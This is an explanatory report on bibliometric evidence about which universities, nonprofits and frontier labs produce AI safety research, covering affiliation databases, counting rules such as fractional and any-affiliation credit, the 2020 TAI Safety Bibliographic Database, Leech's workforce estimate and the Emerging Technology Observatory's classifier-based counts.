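# Bibliometric evidence on where AI safety research originates

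## How papers are credited to institutions

Bibliometrics is the study of research through its publication records, which show who wrote a paper, where they worked, and which later papers cited it. AI safety is the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Researchers can use its publication records to estimate how much of the work comes from universities, from nonprofits and governments, and from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A count of papers can show who writes them, but it cannot settle who first had the ideas.

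Existing estimates disagree, sometimes even on whether universities or companies publish the most. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page, which counts English-language articles from 2019 to 2024, ranks Carnegie Mellon University first with 646 articles and Tsinghua University second with 588. The top six are all universities except for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the highest-ranked company is seventh, with 363. *What holds AI safety together?*, a network study by a group of social science doctoral students covering 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind as the three institutions with the most papers.

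Both results can be right, because the two studies count different sets of papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory attributes 11,829 articles to the United States alone, while the students chose 200 papers by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. The crediting rule is the same in each study: an institution is credited with a paper if at least one author is affiliated with it.

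Anyone who counts AI safety research by institution has to decide which papers are about safety, which institution gets the credit when several share a paper, and whether to add up papers or citations. A narrow definition of safety covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk from highly capable systems, while a broad one also includes the robustness, reliability and explainability of any AI system. All three decisions rely on the affiliation record.

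### Where affiliation records come from

An affiliation is the institution an author names on a paper, or that a database records for that author. Several of the safety counts use OpenAlex, an open database of papers, authors, affiliations and citations. It holds one record for each author of each paper. According to OpenAlex's *Authorships* page, the record includes the name as printed, the author's place in the byline, whether this is the corresponding author, and the institutions the author listed. The text comes from Crossref (a registry where publishers deposit details of their papers), PubMed, ORCID, a repository or the publisher's website.

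Printed affiliations are messy, so a program has to match each one to an entry in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a public list of institutions. According to OpenAlex's *Raw affiliation strings* page, the matcher in use since 28 September 2026 identifies exactly the right institutions for 89% of a random sample, up from 73% for its predecessor. Repeating an older count today may therefore give different, mostly higher numbers. The remaining errors most often affect organizations with no ROR entry, and small or young nonprofits are likely to lack one.

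Some researchers take affiliations directly from the papers instead of from databases. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, did so because databases omit or misrecord papers from AAAI and IJCAI, two large AI conferences. They used software to extract 25,581 distinct affiliation texts from 20,549 PDFs. A matching program matched 22,408 of these to only 2,648 institutions. Four people spent about 35 hours sorting the cases on which their automatic classifiers disagreed.

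Another source is OpenReview, a site where several machine learning conferences run their peer review. It asks authors to enter their own career history. According to its guide, *Entering institutional data*, every position needs a start date, and independent researchers can use a ready-made entry. The dates show where an author worked when a paper came out, if the author keeps the profile current.

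### How the records fail

Blank entries are common. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected 44,832 AI preprints (papers that authors post online before peer review) from 2025 and could not place 16,462 of them in academia, industry or both. When they inspected 50 of the unplaced papers by hand, about 62% were academic and 30% had authors from both sectors. The shares among the papers they could place were similar, at 65% and 26%, so the blank entries seem to have lowered that year's totals without changing the shares much. A sample of 50 is too small to rule out a moderate difference, though.

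The share of papers with no recorded institution also varies by year. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined over 13 million journal articles and found that in the September 2025 copy of OpenAlex, 95% of articles from 2023 had an institution attached, compared with 61% of those from 2025. This is probably partly because some large publishers, including Elsevier, do not send affiliations to Crossref. A broad count of safety papers that draws on journals could therefore show an institution's output falling in 2024 and 2025 when only its affiliation records had become less complete. Counts that take affiliations from conference PDFs do not have this problem.

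Wrong affiliations are harder to spot than missing ones. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database's strengths and limits, describes a test by Bordignon on the French engineering school École des Ponts. A search for the school found 93% of its papers, but 24% of the results belonged to other institutions. In another record, OpenAlex's software had mixed the author's employer with organizations from the funding statement and a South Korean pharmaceutical company that had no evident connection to the paper. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) likewise rates OpenAlex's affiliations for individual institutions as less precise than those of Scopus, a commercial database. That comparison covered leading journals, where its authors suspect the data are better than average.

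Very long author lists are a smaller problem. OpenAlex supplies only the first 100 authors of a paper, so anyone who computes shares from that list will miss the rest. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* reports that a search by affiliation now covers the later authors too.

Even a complete and accurate record may not settle which institution to credit, because people hold two posts or change jobs. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which compares five companies with six American universities, assigns each author one affiliation. If an author lists several, it uses one of those eleven institutions where possible and otherwise the first listed. This rule favours the institutions under study over all others. In *What holds AI safety together?*, fewer than 10% of authors have different affiliations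 on different papers, yet these people make up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness centrality, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between two other people in the network. Most of them changed sector in mid-career. A researcher who did the work at a university and joined a lab before publication might list either institution.

Frontier labs publish some of their research only on their own websites, so it never enters a database. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex and had to collect Anthropic's and OpenAI's output from the companies' sites.

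### Five ways to credit a shared paper

*Mathematical reflections on modified fractional counting* (2025) distinguishes participation in a paper, which is a yes-or-no matter, from contribution to it, which comes in amounts. Any-affiliation counting measures participation: every institution with at least one author on a paper gets credit for one whole paper. Bibliometricians usually call it full or whole counting. Fractional counting measures contribution, as far as a byline can show it. Each institution gets the share of the paper that equals its share of the authors:

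credit for one paper = authors from the institution ÷ all authors of the paper

An institution's total is the sum of these fractions over the corpus. "Fractional" counting can also mean dividing each paper equally among its institutions, regardless of how many authors came from each.

The other rules credit each paper to a single institution or sector. First-author crediting gives the whole paper to the institution of the first-listed author, who in machine learning has usually done most of the work. Yamauchi and Katsurai used the first author's sector to judge who leads joint papers, and concluded that academia mostly does. Listing the main contributor first is a convention, however, and OpenAlex warns that its position field records printed order, not credit or seniority. In primary-organization crediting, a person or a language model reads the paper and decides which organization led it.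 Majority-of-authors crediting gives the paper to the institution or sector that has more than half of the authors.

A hypothetical paper has four authors. The first is a university student who did the work through a fellowship program, such as MATS, that pairs junior researchers with mentors employed elsewhere. The second is another student at the same university. The third works for a nonprofit, and the fourth, who mentored the project, works at a frontier lab. The byline lists the university, the nonprofit and the lab, but the fellowship program appears only in the acknowledgments.

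| Rule | University | Frontier lab | Nonprofit | Fellowship program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-affiliation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fractional | 2/4 = 0.5 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0 |
| First-author | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Primary-organization | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority-of-authors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The primary-organization row assumes a judge who reads the acknowledgments and treats the fellowship program as the host of the project. A judge who looked only at the byline would probably choose the university. The last row credits no institution because the rule requires more than half of the authors, and the university has two of the four. If having the largest group were enough, the paper would be credited to the university.

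The fractional row also depends on how second affiliations are counted. If the first student had listed the fellowship program as a second affiliation, whoever counts the papers would have to split that student's quarter into two eighths, or the shares would add up to five quarters of a paper. Under the one-affiliation rule of Strauss and colleagues, the whole quarter would go to the university if it were one of their six.

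The counting method doesn't matter much for one paper, but across 100 papers like this one, the frontier lab would be credited with 100 by any affiliation, 25 by fractional counting and none by first author. Similar gaps appear in real counts. In a 2026 dataset of conference papers, Google DeepMind has 107 safety papers by any affiliation and 42 as primary organization.

Bibliometricians have argued over this choice for decades. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports that most studies comparing the two main methods prefer fractional counting. The common complaint against full counting is that the institutions' totals sum to more than the number of papers in existence (three for the invented paper). According to *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015), most analyses nevertheless use full counting,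 and its defenders say that it is easier to understand and that fractional counting discourages collaboration. The paper replies that fractional counting is neutral and that full counting gives extra credit for collaborating. *Validation of counting methods in bibliometrics* (2020) notes that many studies give no reason for their choice of method.

Fractional counting seems the better default for measuring where safety research originates, because it divides a fixed amount of research among its producers. Any-affiliation counting is the right way to measure how much of the literature frontier-lab staff helped write. Neither method counts a mentor who shaped a project but isn't listed as an author.

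### Papers or citations

The remaining decision is whether to count every paper equally or weight papers by citations. A citation count is the number of later papers that list a given paper among their references. It roughly measures how much other researchers used or noticed the work, but it does not distinguish criticism from praise. The student paper *What holds AI safety together?* considers citations but leaves them out, partly because of this ambiguity and partly for lack of a convincing way to adjust for a paper's age. A paper from 2020 has had six years to gather citations and one from this autumn has had only weeks, so in a fast-growing field the totals favor institutions that published early.

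Citation counts also favor well-known institutions. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026), which describes a system for spotting promising new papers, tests whether an institution's record of early citations predicts which of its papers will become hits, beyond what its researchers' own records predict. Hits were 46% more frequent at institutions with stronger records (a risk ratio of 1.46), and the ratio was 1.31 after finer adjustment for size. Better work could explain this, but the relation reversed when the outcome was acceptance at a top venue, so reputation seems to be at least part of the explanation.

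Counting citations instead of papers can change which institutions rank highest. After fractional adjustment, Strauss and colleagues credit the six universities they studied with 3,578 papers on generative AI and the five companies with 1,527. The companies have more citations, with 119,845 to the universities' 78,858.

### Sorting institutions into sectors

Any statement about "academia" or "industry" also requires assigning each institution a type. OpenAlex's *Institution Types Overview* lists eight, taken from ROR: education, company, nonprofit, government, healthcare, facility, archive and other. Few studies keep all eight. Yamauchi and Katsurai treat only "company" as industry and everything else as academic, including nonprofits. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, a survey of 100 papers from a language-processing conference, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) give nonprofits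 their own class but group government institutes with academia, reasoning that both tend to serve the general public. Under either scheme, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, counts as academic.

Aitken and colleagues also give each paper a single label. They count a paper as industry if it has at least one industry author, as nonprofit if it has a nonprofit author but no industry author, and as academic otherwise. They reason that even one industry or nonprofit author probably gives the team access to that institution's resources. Under this rule, 44 of their 100 papers are industry, 6 are nonprofit and 50 are academic. The invented paper above, with one lab author in four, would count as industry. Classifying papers by the majority of their authors instead changed the main results only slightly, which suggests that company authors were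 seldom a small minority on the papers in their sample.

Nonprofits are hard to place for practical reasons too. When the printed affiliation doesn't settle the matter, Maganur and Kejriwal use the author's email address. Addresses in .gov count as academic, those in .ai or .co as industry, and some in .org as unknown. This works poorly for AI safety. Among the safety organizations listed in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), four nonprofits are split between domains, with the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI using .ai and METR and Redwood Research using .org. The same list includes the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which is part of the University of California, Berkeley, so its papers may appear under its own name or the university's. Studies must also decide whether to credit a company's papers to its parent. *KnowMe Paper Radar* counts DeepMind as part of Google,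 and a study that separates them will show two smaller institutions.

Fellowship programs are the hardest to credit, because fellows often have a university and mentors always have another employer. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, argued in a comment on *What holds AI safety together?* that much safety research comes out of such programs, and that this might help explain why universities look so central in the students' network. He put MATS's output at about 185 papers, nearly as many as the entire corpus. Kidd has an interest in the point as head of a fellowship program, but the students conceded that fellows might be listing their graduate programs as their affiliation, and said they would check how often this happens.

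## The 2020 counts of safety research inside and outside universities

Three early counts of AI safety research date from 2020, and each used a different test of what counts as safety research. Two appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and that took up the risks of advanced AI early. In July, Gavin Leech estimated how much academic work helps to make advanced AI safe, whether or not the researchers intended it to. In December, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel published a list of papers written with that intention. The third count, by researchers at the University of Zagreb, selected papers by topic.

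### The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database

Riedel and Deibel (2020) wrote *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* to help donors compare safety organizations. TAI stands for transformative AI, which usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A paper qualified if concern about the safety of such AI directly motivated it and if it substantively informed the problem. It didn't have to mention transformative AI, since some researchers work in places where the subject would seem too strange. A paper was excluded if someone would probably have written it without that concern. Riedel and Deibel generally left out work on the safety of self-driving cars and kept work on the foundations of decision theory for advanced AI. The intended readers had to be researchers, but the paper didn't have to be peer reviewed or of high quality.

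The database has about 930 items. Some 360 of these are papers, books and reports from 2016 to 2020 linked to at least one of 17 organizations with a stated interest in the safety of transformative AI. Riedel and Deibel tried to make this set complete and used only it for most of their analysis. They collected the other 570 or so items less systematically. These include older papers, papers from other institutions, and 358 pieces of web content, nearly half of them posts on three forums.

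Six of the 17 organizations are university centers (two at Oxford, two at Cambridge, one at Berkeley and one at Georgetown), two are frontier labs (DeepMind and OpenAI), and nine are nonprofits and training programs. The four that contributed most to technical safety research were the two frontier labs and two of the university centers, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

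The 2020 counts are weak evidence about universities in general because of how the database assigns credit. Riedel and Deibel linked a paper to an organization if an author listed it as an affiliation or if the paper acknowledged its funding. In a few cases they added or removed a link after the organization told them how much support it had given. They then split each paper equally among the linked organizations. A paper by a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute counted toward the institute, not Oxford. If a computer scientist elsewhere in Oxford had no tie to any of the 17 organizations, the analysis by organization left their paper out.

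The count also leaves out university authors on joint papers. If the nonprofit and the lab behind the invented four-author paper in the previous section were on the list of 17, each would get credit for half of the paper, and the university would get none, although half of the authors worked there.

The annual counts show roughly how much the list of organizations leaves out. The figures below cover technical safety papers in traditional formats. They exclude blog posts and work on forecasting, governance and strategy (which Riedel and Deibel call "meta safety"). The row for other sources is the total minus the first row.

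| Technical safety papers | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to the 17 organizations | 73 | 50 |
| From anywhere else | 19 | 32 |
| Total | 92 | 82 |
| Share from anywhere else | 21% | 39% |

Papers from outside the 17 organizations could come from university departments, other companies or people working alone, so the last row is not a university share. Its counts are also probably too low in both years, because Riedel and Deibel could ask the 17 organizations for lists of their papers but could find other papers only by going through reviews and bibliographies. The rise from 19 to 32 is small enough that it could be an accident of that search, although later conference data show strong growth in safety papers from outside dedicated organizations.

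Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall from 73 to 50. It affected all four of the largest contributors and was mostly in conference papers, which suggests the pandemic was the cause, but conference papers on meta safety increased in the same year. Late reporting is another possible cause, since an organization can't list a paper its staff haven't yet told it about, but that should have affected meta safety too. Their dating rule should have raised the 2020 count, because a preprint counts in the year it appears but moves to a later year once a journal or conference publishes it, so the latest year gains older papers. With web content included, the count rises from 125 in 2019 to 161 in 2020, but a blog post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper, and their selection of posts was haphazard. They decided not to chart the output of individual organizations over time.

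The totals are also less complete for some organizations than for others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had by then stopped publishing most of its research. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, didn't require them to acknowledge its help. Small organizations were more likely than large ones to answer Riedel and Deibel's emails.

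### Selecting papers by motive or by content

In the comments under Riedel and Deibel's post, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt objected to the rule about motive. He compared two papers from the same year with the same first author, Dan Hendrycks, both on how well image classifiers handle altered or degraded pictures. The database included *AugMix*, which had co-authors at DeepMind, but left out the paper on common corruptions and perturbations, which had none. The omitted paper had about four times as many citations and would have led the 2019 list by a wide margin.

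Steinhardt thought the rule worked against junior doctoral students at universities, and admitted he was biased because he had written papers with one of the researchers in question. Riedel replied that the database favored safety organizations, not large ones, and that on reflection both kinds of robustness paper probably belonged outside it, since people would have written them even if nobody worried about transformative AI. Steinhardt answered that about half of the DeepMind papers would then have to be removed too, because they covered almost identical topics and some built directly on the university work. Riedel agreed that most of them should be.

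This exchange matters for any count by institution because whoever applies a rule about motive will have to infer the motive from clues, and the easiest clue to find is the author's employer. Steinhardt made this point, and Riedel accepted that it could bias the database toward organizations known for safety. Riedel also said that non-experts can recognize a paper much more easily if it explicitly discusses transformative AI. Researchers at a dedicated institute have good reason to include that discussion, while a student submitting to a mainstream conference may have reasons to leave it out.

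Riedel used "motivated" to mean that a topic was unusually likely to lead to results on transformative AI, not that the researchers had good intentions. Riedel argued that including everything merely relevant to safety would have brought in far too many papers for a side project, and that neither author had the expertise to judge which were important. Steinhardt didn't have a quick alternative, but suggested at least including early papers that had started a productive line of work.

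The two approaches also correspond to two groups that both call their subject AI safety. The University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020), by a researcher with experience of both, describes safety engineers, who have a long history of assuring real-world autonomous systems, and a newer community concerned with transformative and smarter-than-human AI. Counting papers by motive includes the newer community's work but mostly excludes that of safety engineers, which is likely to lower universities' share if safety engineering is the more academic of the two.

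For *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019 on 11 subjects. These ranged from AI ethics, fairness, privacy and explainability to value alignment, reward hacking (when a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend) and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system). They adjusted the search terms until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant.

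They found that research increased markedly from 2015, mostly because of growth in interpretability and explainability. Few papers covered reward hacking and interruptibility, which are closer to the concerns of Riedel and Deibel. The journal *Expert Systems with Applications* supplied 249 articles on technical safety, more than two thirds as many as the entire core of the TAI database, although over a much longer period. "Fuzzy systems" appeared 929 times among the keywords. A rule about motive would plainly exclude much of this research.

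Juric and colleagues report subjects, journals, document types and keywords, but no author affiliations, so their study shows how large the literature is under a broad definition but not where its authors worked. They also warn that much interesting work never reaches peer-reviewed outlets, and that some of it appears only in blogs and their comments.

### Leech's estimate of academic work that helps

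Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, counted people instead of papers. Effective altruists often argued that AI safety was worth working on because so few people did. In 2017, the careers organization 80,000 Hours put the number at under 100 worldwide. Leech thought such figures were too low because they left out academics whose safety-relevant work was useful for other reasons. Research on robustness, for example, makes present systems more reliable and may also help to control much more capable ones.

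The argument depends on what Leech calls the mid-term safety hypothesis. In its weak form, at least some work on current systems will carry over to aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Leech then estimated the share of academic AI research that is relevant to safety, SR:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI work that aims at capabilities, meaning what systems can do.
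- S is the share that aims at short-term safety, the safety of present systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

The first product covers capabilities research that happens to help with short-term safety and, through it, long-term safety. The second covers research that was about short-term safety from the start. Multiplying SR by the number of academics gives the size of the hidden safety workforce. Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI. To be conservative, Leech then discounted this adjacent work by 80%, counting each unit as one fifth of a unit of work aimed explicitly at AGI.

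An example with invented values shows the steps. Suppose that 80% of AI work is on capabilities (C = 0.8), 5% is on short-term safety (S = 0.05), 5% of the capabilities work overlaps with short-term safety (CS = 0.05), and 10% of short-term safety work helps in the long term (SL = 0.1). Then

SR = (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.004 + 0.005 = 0.009

With 90,000 academics, that makes 810 full-time equivalents, or 162 after discounting each to one fifth of the value. Leech knew of 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, since late 2018, and believed that 37 of them worked on safety full-time. A yearly review of the field for 2019 covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or near the effective altruist community. With these values, academia would contribute somewhat more than the dedicated community, even after the discount.

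The result is very sensitive to the inputs, however. Each row below changes one value and leaves the others as they were.

| Values | Relevant share (SR) | Full-time equivalents | After 80% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.9% | 810 | 162 |
| CS = 0.2 instead of 0.05 | 2.1% | 1,890 | 378 |
| SL = 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 2.7% | 2,430 | 486 |
| SL = 0.01 instead of 0.1 | 0.09% | 81 | 16 |

The estimate depends little on the number of academics, since raising it from 84,000 to 103,000 increases the undiscounted figure only from 756 to 927. SL matters most because it multiplies both parts of the formula, and it is also the value people disagree about most. Leech acknowledged that if short-term and long-term safety are separate kinds of problem, the relevance of academic work falls to nearly zero. The discount is no more certain. One commenter, Vojta, could imagine that not knowing about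 catastrophic risk makes a researcher's work only 10% less useful, but would not have been too surprised by 98%. In the example, those discounts would leave 729 or 16 full-time equivalents.

Leech called the confidence interval vast and told readers not to trust the average outputs. Leech claimed only that academia's contribution is probably of at least the same order of magnitude as the dedicated community's. The estimate excludes industry, the social sciences, and the value of senior academics who can train others, which makes it more cautious.

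### The dispute over value

Buck Shlegeris, later chief technology officer of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions. Shlegeris thought it more likely that the discount should be much larger, because alignment probably needs focused attention and people pursuing other goals will seldom solve its core problems. Shlegeris estimated that the dedicated community did something like 70% of the work, weighted by value.

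In the worked example, with 110 people in the dedicated community, that would leave academia with the equivalent of about 47 people instead of 162, which would require a discount of 94%.

Shlegeris also used Leech's own evidence to dispute the estimate. To check the model, Leech had listed useful ideas from academia, such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers goals from behavior. Shlegeris counted nine over two decades, and said Leech had named two ideas from the dedicated community in 2019 alone that seemed more significant. Leech replied that the nine were just the ones that had come to mind. But Leech agreed that value weights were clearly better than headcounts, which were merely easier to get, and asked whether anyone had reviewed the field's contributions in a way that would supply such weights.

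Neither side had data on value, and both had a stake in the answer. Leech declared being a doctoral student as a conflict of interest, and Shlegeris belonged to the dedicated community. Another commenter agreed with Shlegeris and expected much future safety work to come from outside the community, but thought industry might do it without academia ever becoming involved. In a later assessment of the post, Leech concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", and also expected industry to play a bigger role.

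### University work that Leech did not count as academic

For the question of where research originates, Leech's most important choice is how to classify work that the effective altruism (EA) community does at universities. The post uses "EA safety" for all work done at places such as the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI, and by independent researchers. Leech guessed that maybe a third of this work took place at universities, but counted all of it as the community's to avoid double counting. "Academia" in the post therefore means academics outside the community, and excludes the university centers best known for safety research.

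An affiliation count would include that third of the community in academia. In the worked example, Leech's division gives academia 162 of 272 effective full-time equivalents, or 60%. Moving a third of the community's 110 people to academia raises its share to 73%.

The same correction changes the meaning of Shlegeris's estimate. If the dedicated community did 70% of the work by value and a third of that happened at universities, then universities account for about 23 of those 70 percentage points. Adding the remaining 30% brings their share to 53%. This calculation combines two people's guesses, and it assumes that the community's university work was as valuable as the rest of its work and that everyone outside the community was an academic. Still, Shlegeris could have been right that the dedicated community did most of the work by value, even if people employed at universities did slightly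 more than half of the total.

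## A worldwide count under a broad definition

Riedel and Deibel looked for papers from 17 safety organizations, so their main analysis left out most university research. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Research Almanac*, an online dashboard, draws on the world's scholarly literature and counts every article that a trained program classifies as AI safety. The observatory (ETO) is a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Semafor reported in 2024 that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, a prominent advocate of AI safety.

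The 2026 edition covers 2019 to 2024. It includes 11,829 articles with at least one author from an American organization. These are 21% of the total, so the total must be about 56,000, some 60 times the size of the whole 2020 database. Much of the difference comes from the definition of safety, which the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025), a post about the previous edition, calls "very broad". Few papers that meet this definition would also meet a narrow one.

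### How the classifier picks articles

The Emerging Technology Observatory counts research that aims to make AI systems do their intended job in real use with few harmful side effects. The count includes work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. It leaves out most work on privacy, purely philosophical arguments about fairness, research agendas, and studies of the research field itself. Policy papers and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify. These exclusions probably lower the counts for dedicated safety organizations more than for university departments, because agendas and conceptual papers make up a larger share of the safety organizations' work.

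The articles come from CSET's Merged Academic Corpus, which has over 280 million records. According to the *Documentation* of this corpus by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), CSET combines OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, The Lens, Papers with Code and a large preprint server. A program merges two records if they agree on at least two of title, abstract, reference list and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), or on one of these plus the year or the authors' surnames. A preprint and its conference version should therefore count once, under the earlier year. Another program matches the printed affiliations to organizations. ETO then uses any-affiliation counting.

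One classifier identifies articles about AI, and a second identifies which of those are about safety. To build the second, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labeled each one as about safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of them using the same written definition, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time.

The team then wrote 83 simple rules that each vote on whether an article is about safety. Most check the title, abstract, place of publication or year for particular words or dates, and 14 use groups of articles with similar wording. The team kept only those that were right at least 74% of the time. It used the votes to give provisional labels to a larger set, which included 15,000 articles nobody had read, and trained a statistical model on those labels.

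When ETO tested the classifier against the staff's labels, 73.1% of the articles it selected were about safety (precision), and it selected 79.8% of the safety articles (recall).

These error rates don't apply directly to the Almanac, because safety research made up a much larger share of the test articles than it does of the literature. ETO also reports an average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 82.5% across the safety and non-safety articles. Together, the published figures imply that about 31% of the test articles were about safety, whereas ETO estimates that safety makes up about 2% of AI research. The published figures also imply that the classifier wrongly labeled about 13% of the non-safety test articles as safety. At that rate, it would label about 14% of all AI research as safety, seven times as much as it does.

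Most AI papers must therefore be easier to reject than the test articles, some of which came from conferences and workshops related to safety. But ETO hasn't published an error rate for the articles in its totals, and the share wrongly included could be higher or lower than 27%. These errors are probably spread unevenly across institutions, which could affect their ranking, since an institution with a large engineering faculty will publish more papers that use words like "robust" in an unrelated sense. Other researchers could check this using the classifier's labels for OpenAlex records, which ETO releases and describes in its *Documentation* of that dataset.

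### Articles and citations by institution

The Emerging Technology Observatory gives the number of articles and the mean citations per article for the ten most productive organizations. Multiplying the two gives each organization's total citations, rounded to the nearest hundred in the table below. An article is highly cited if it ranks in the top 10% of safety articles from its year by citations.

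| Organization | Articles | Citations per article | Total citations | Highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 90.3 | 58,300 | 126 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 56.5 | 33,200 | 145 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 50.9 | 25,100 | 83 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | 452 | 73.5 | 33,200 | 86 |
| Stanford University | 445 | 71.1 | 31,600 | 93 |
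| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | 34,800 | 87 |
| Google | 363 | 199.5 | 72,400 | 119 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | 358 | 53.0 | 19,000 | not in top ten |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 | 27.5 | 9,400 | not in top ten |
| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 | 32,500 | 86 |

Google ranks seventh by articles and first by citations, with about 24% more citations than Carnegie Mellon. Microsoft ranks tenth by articles and sixth by citations. Tsinghua has the most highly cited articles, followed by Carnegie Mellon and Google. The top ten on this measure also includes two universities that are not in the table, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore (75 articles) and the University of Washington (73).

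Google's lead in citations comes almost entirely from its 119 highly cited articles, which average 540 citations each and account for 89% of its total. Its other 244 articles average about 33, compared with about 24 for Carnegie Mellon's other articles. Because the total depends so heavily on a few articles, it is also sensitive to the classifier's mistakes. One wrongly selected article with 10,000 citations would make up a seventh of Google's total but add only one to its count of highly cited articles, so the count is more reliable. The count also doesn't favor institutions that published early, because each article is compared only with others from the same year.

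IBM ranks third among companies, after Google and Microsoft, with 241 articles. The rest of the top ten are Amazon (194), Tencent (162), Alibaba (125), Meta (124), the German engineering company Bosch (93), Nvidia (83) and Baidu (76). OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, so each has at most 76 articles.

That figure is weak evidence of how much safety research the two labs did, since the corpus doesn't cover their websites and Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex. Google DeepMind isn't listed separately either. The Emerging Technology Observatory warns that the corpus doesn't group the parts of an organization under their parent, so DeepMind's articles may be missing from Google's 363. If they are, DeepMind also has at most 76 articles.

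ETO publishes no totals for all universities or all companies, although the corpus assigns most organizations a type. The ten top-ranked companies have at most 1,787 articles between them, about 3% of the total, and the eight academic organizations in the table have at most 3,735, about 7%. Around 90% of the articles therefore have no recorded author from any of these 18 organizations.

Universities probably wrote most of the remainder. Their counts fall slowly with rank, and the eighth academic organization has 340 articles, compared with 93 for the eighth company. Together, smaller companies could still account for a substantial share.

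### Changes between editions

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has published figures for three overlapping six-year periods. *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) covers 2017 to 2022, and the 2025 post covers 2018 to 2023. Article counts marked "about" below are calculated from ETO's rounded totals and percentages.

| | 2024 post | 2025 post | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
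| All safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 |
| American share | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| American articles | about 12,000 | about 13,500 | 11,829 |
| Chinese share | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Chinese articles | about 3,600 | about 5,400 | 6,772 |
| American share of highly cited articles | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Chinese share of highly cited articles | 20% | 18% | 16% |

Google's position also changed. The 2024 post lists Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the largest producers and ranks Google first for highly cited articles. A year later, the list of largest producers began with Google, and Carnegie Mellon ranked first for highly cited articles. Google now ranks seventh for number of articles and third for highly cited ones.

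ETO must have changed its data for the years that the last two periods share, because a real decline in Google's output can't explain its drop from first to seventh. The periods have five of their six years in common, so a real decline could come only from replacing 2018 with 2024. For Google to go from level with Carnegie Mellon or ahead of it in 2018–2023 to 283 articles behind in 2019–2024, Google's lead in 2018 and Carnegie Mellon's lead in 2024 would have to add up to at least 283 articles. This is hardly possible, since Google averages about 60 articles a year and Carnegie Mellon about 108.

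The American total also suggests that the data were revised. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so dropping 2018 and adding 2024 should have raised the total above 13,500, but it fell to 11,829. If each country's output grew at a steady rate, the current data would contain roughly 10,700 American articles for 2018–2023, a fifth fewer than the 2025 post implied, and about 5,000 Chinese articles, only 8% fewer.

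Between the two editions, ETO's documentation records a new program for matching affiliations and updated data sources in August 2025. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) listed six sources for the corpus, including the commercial database Web of Science, which is not among the five listed now. ETO says in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* that affiliations are more accurate in the new edition. If so, Google's earlier total may have included other organizations' papers, or the new program may now separate some of Google's divisions. ETO hasn't published the old and new counts side by side, so it isn't possible to tell which.

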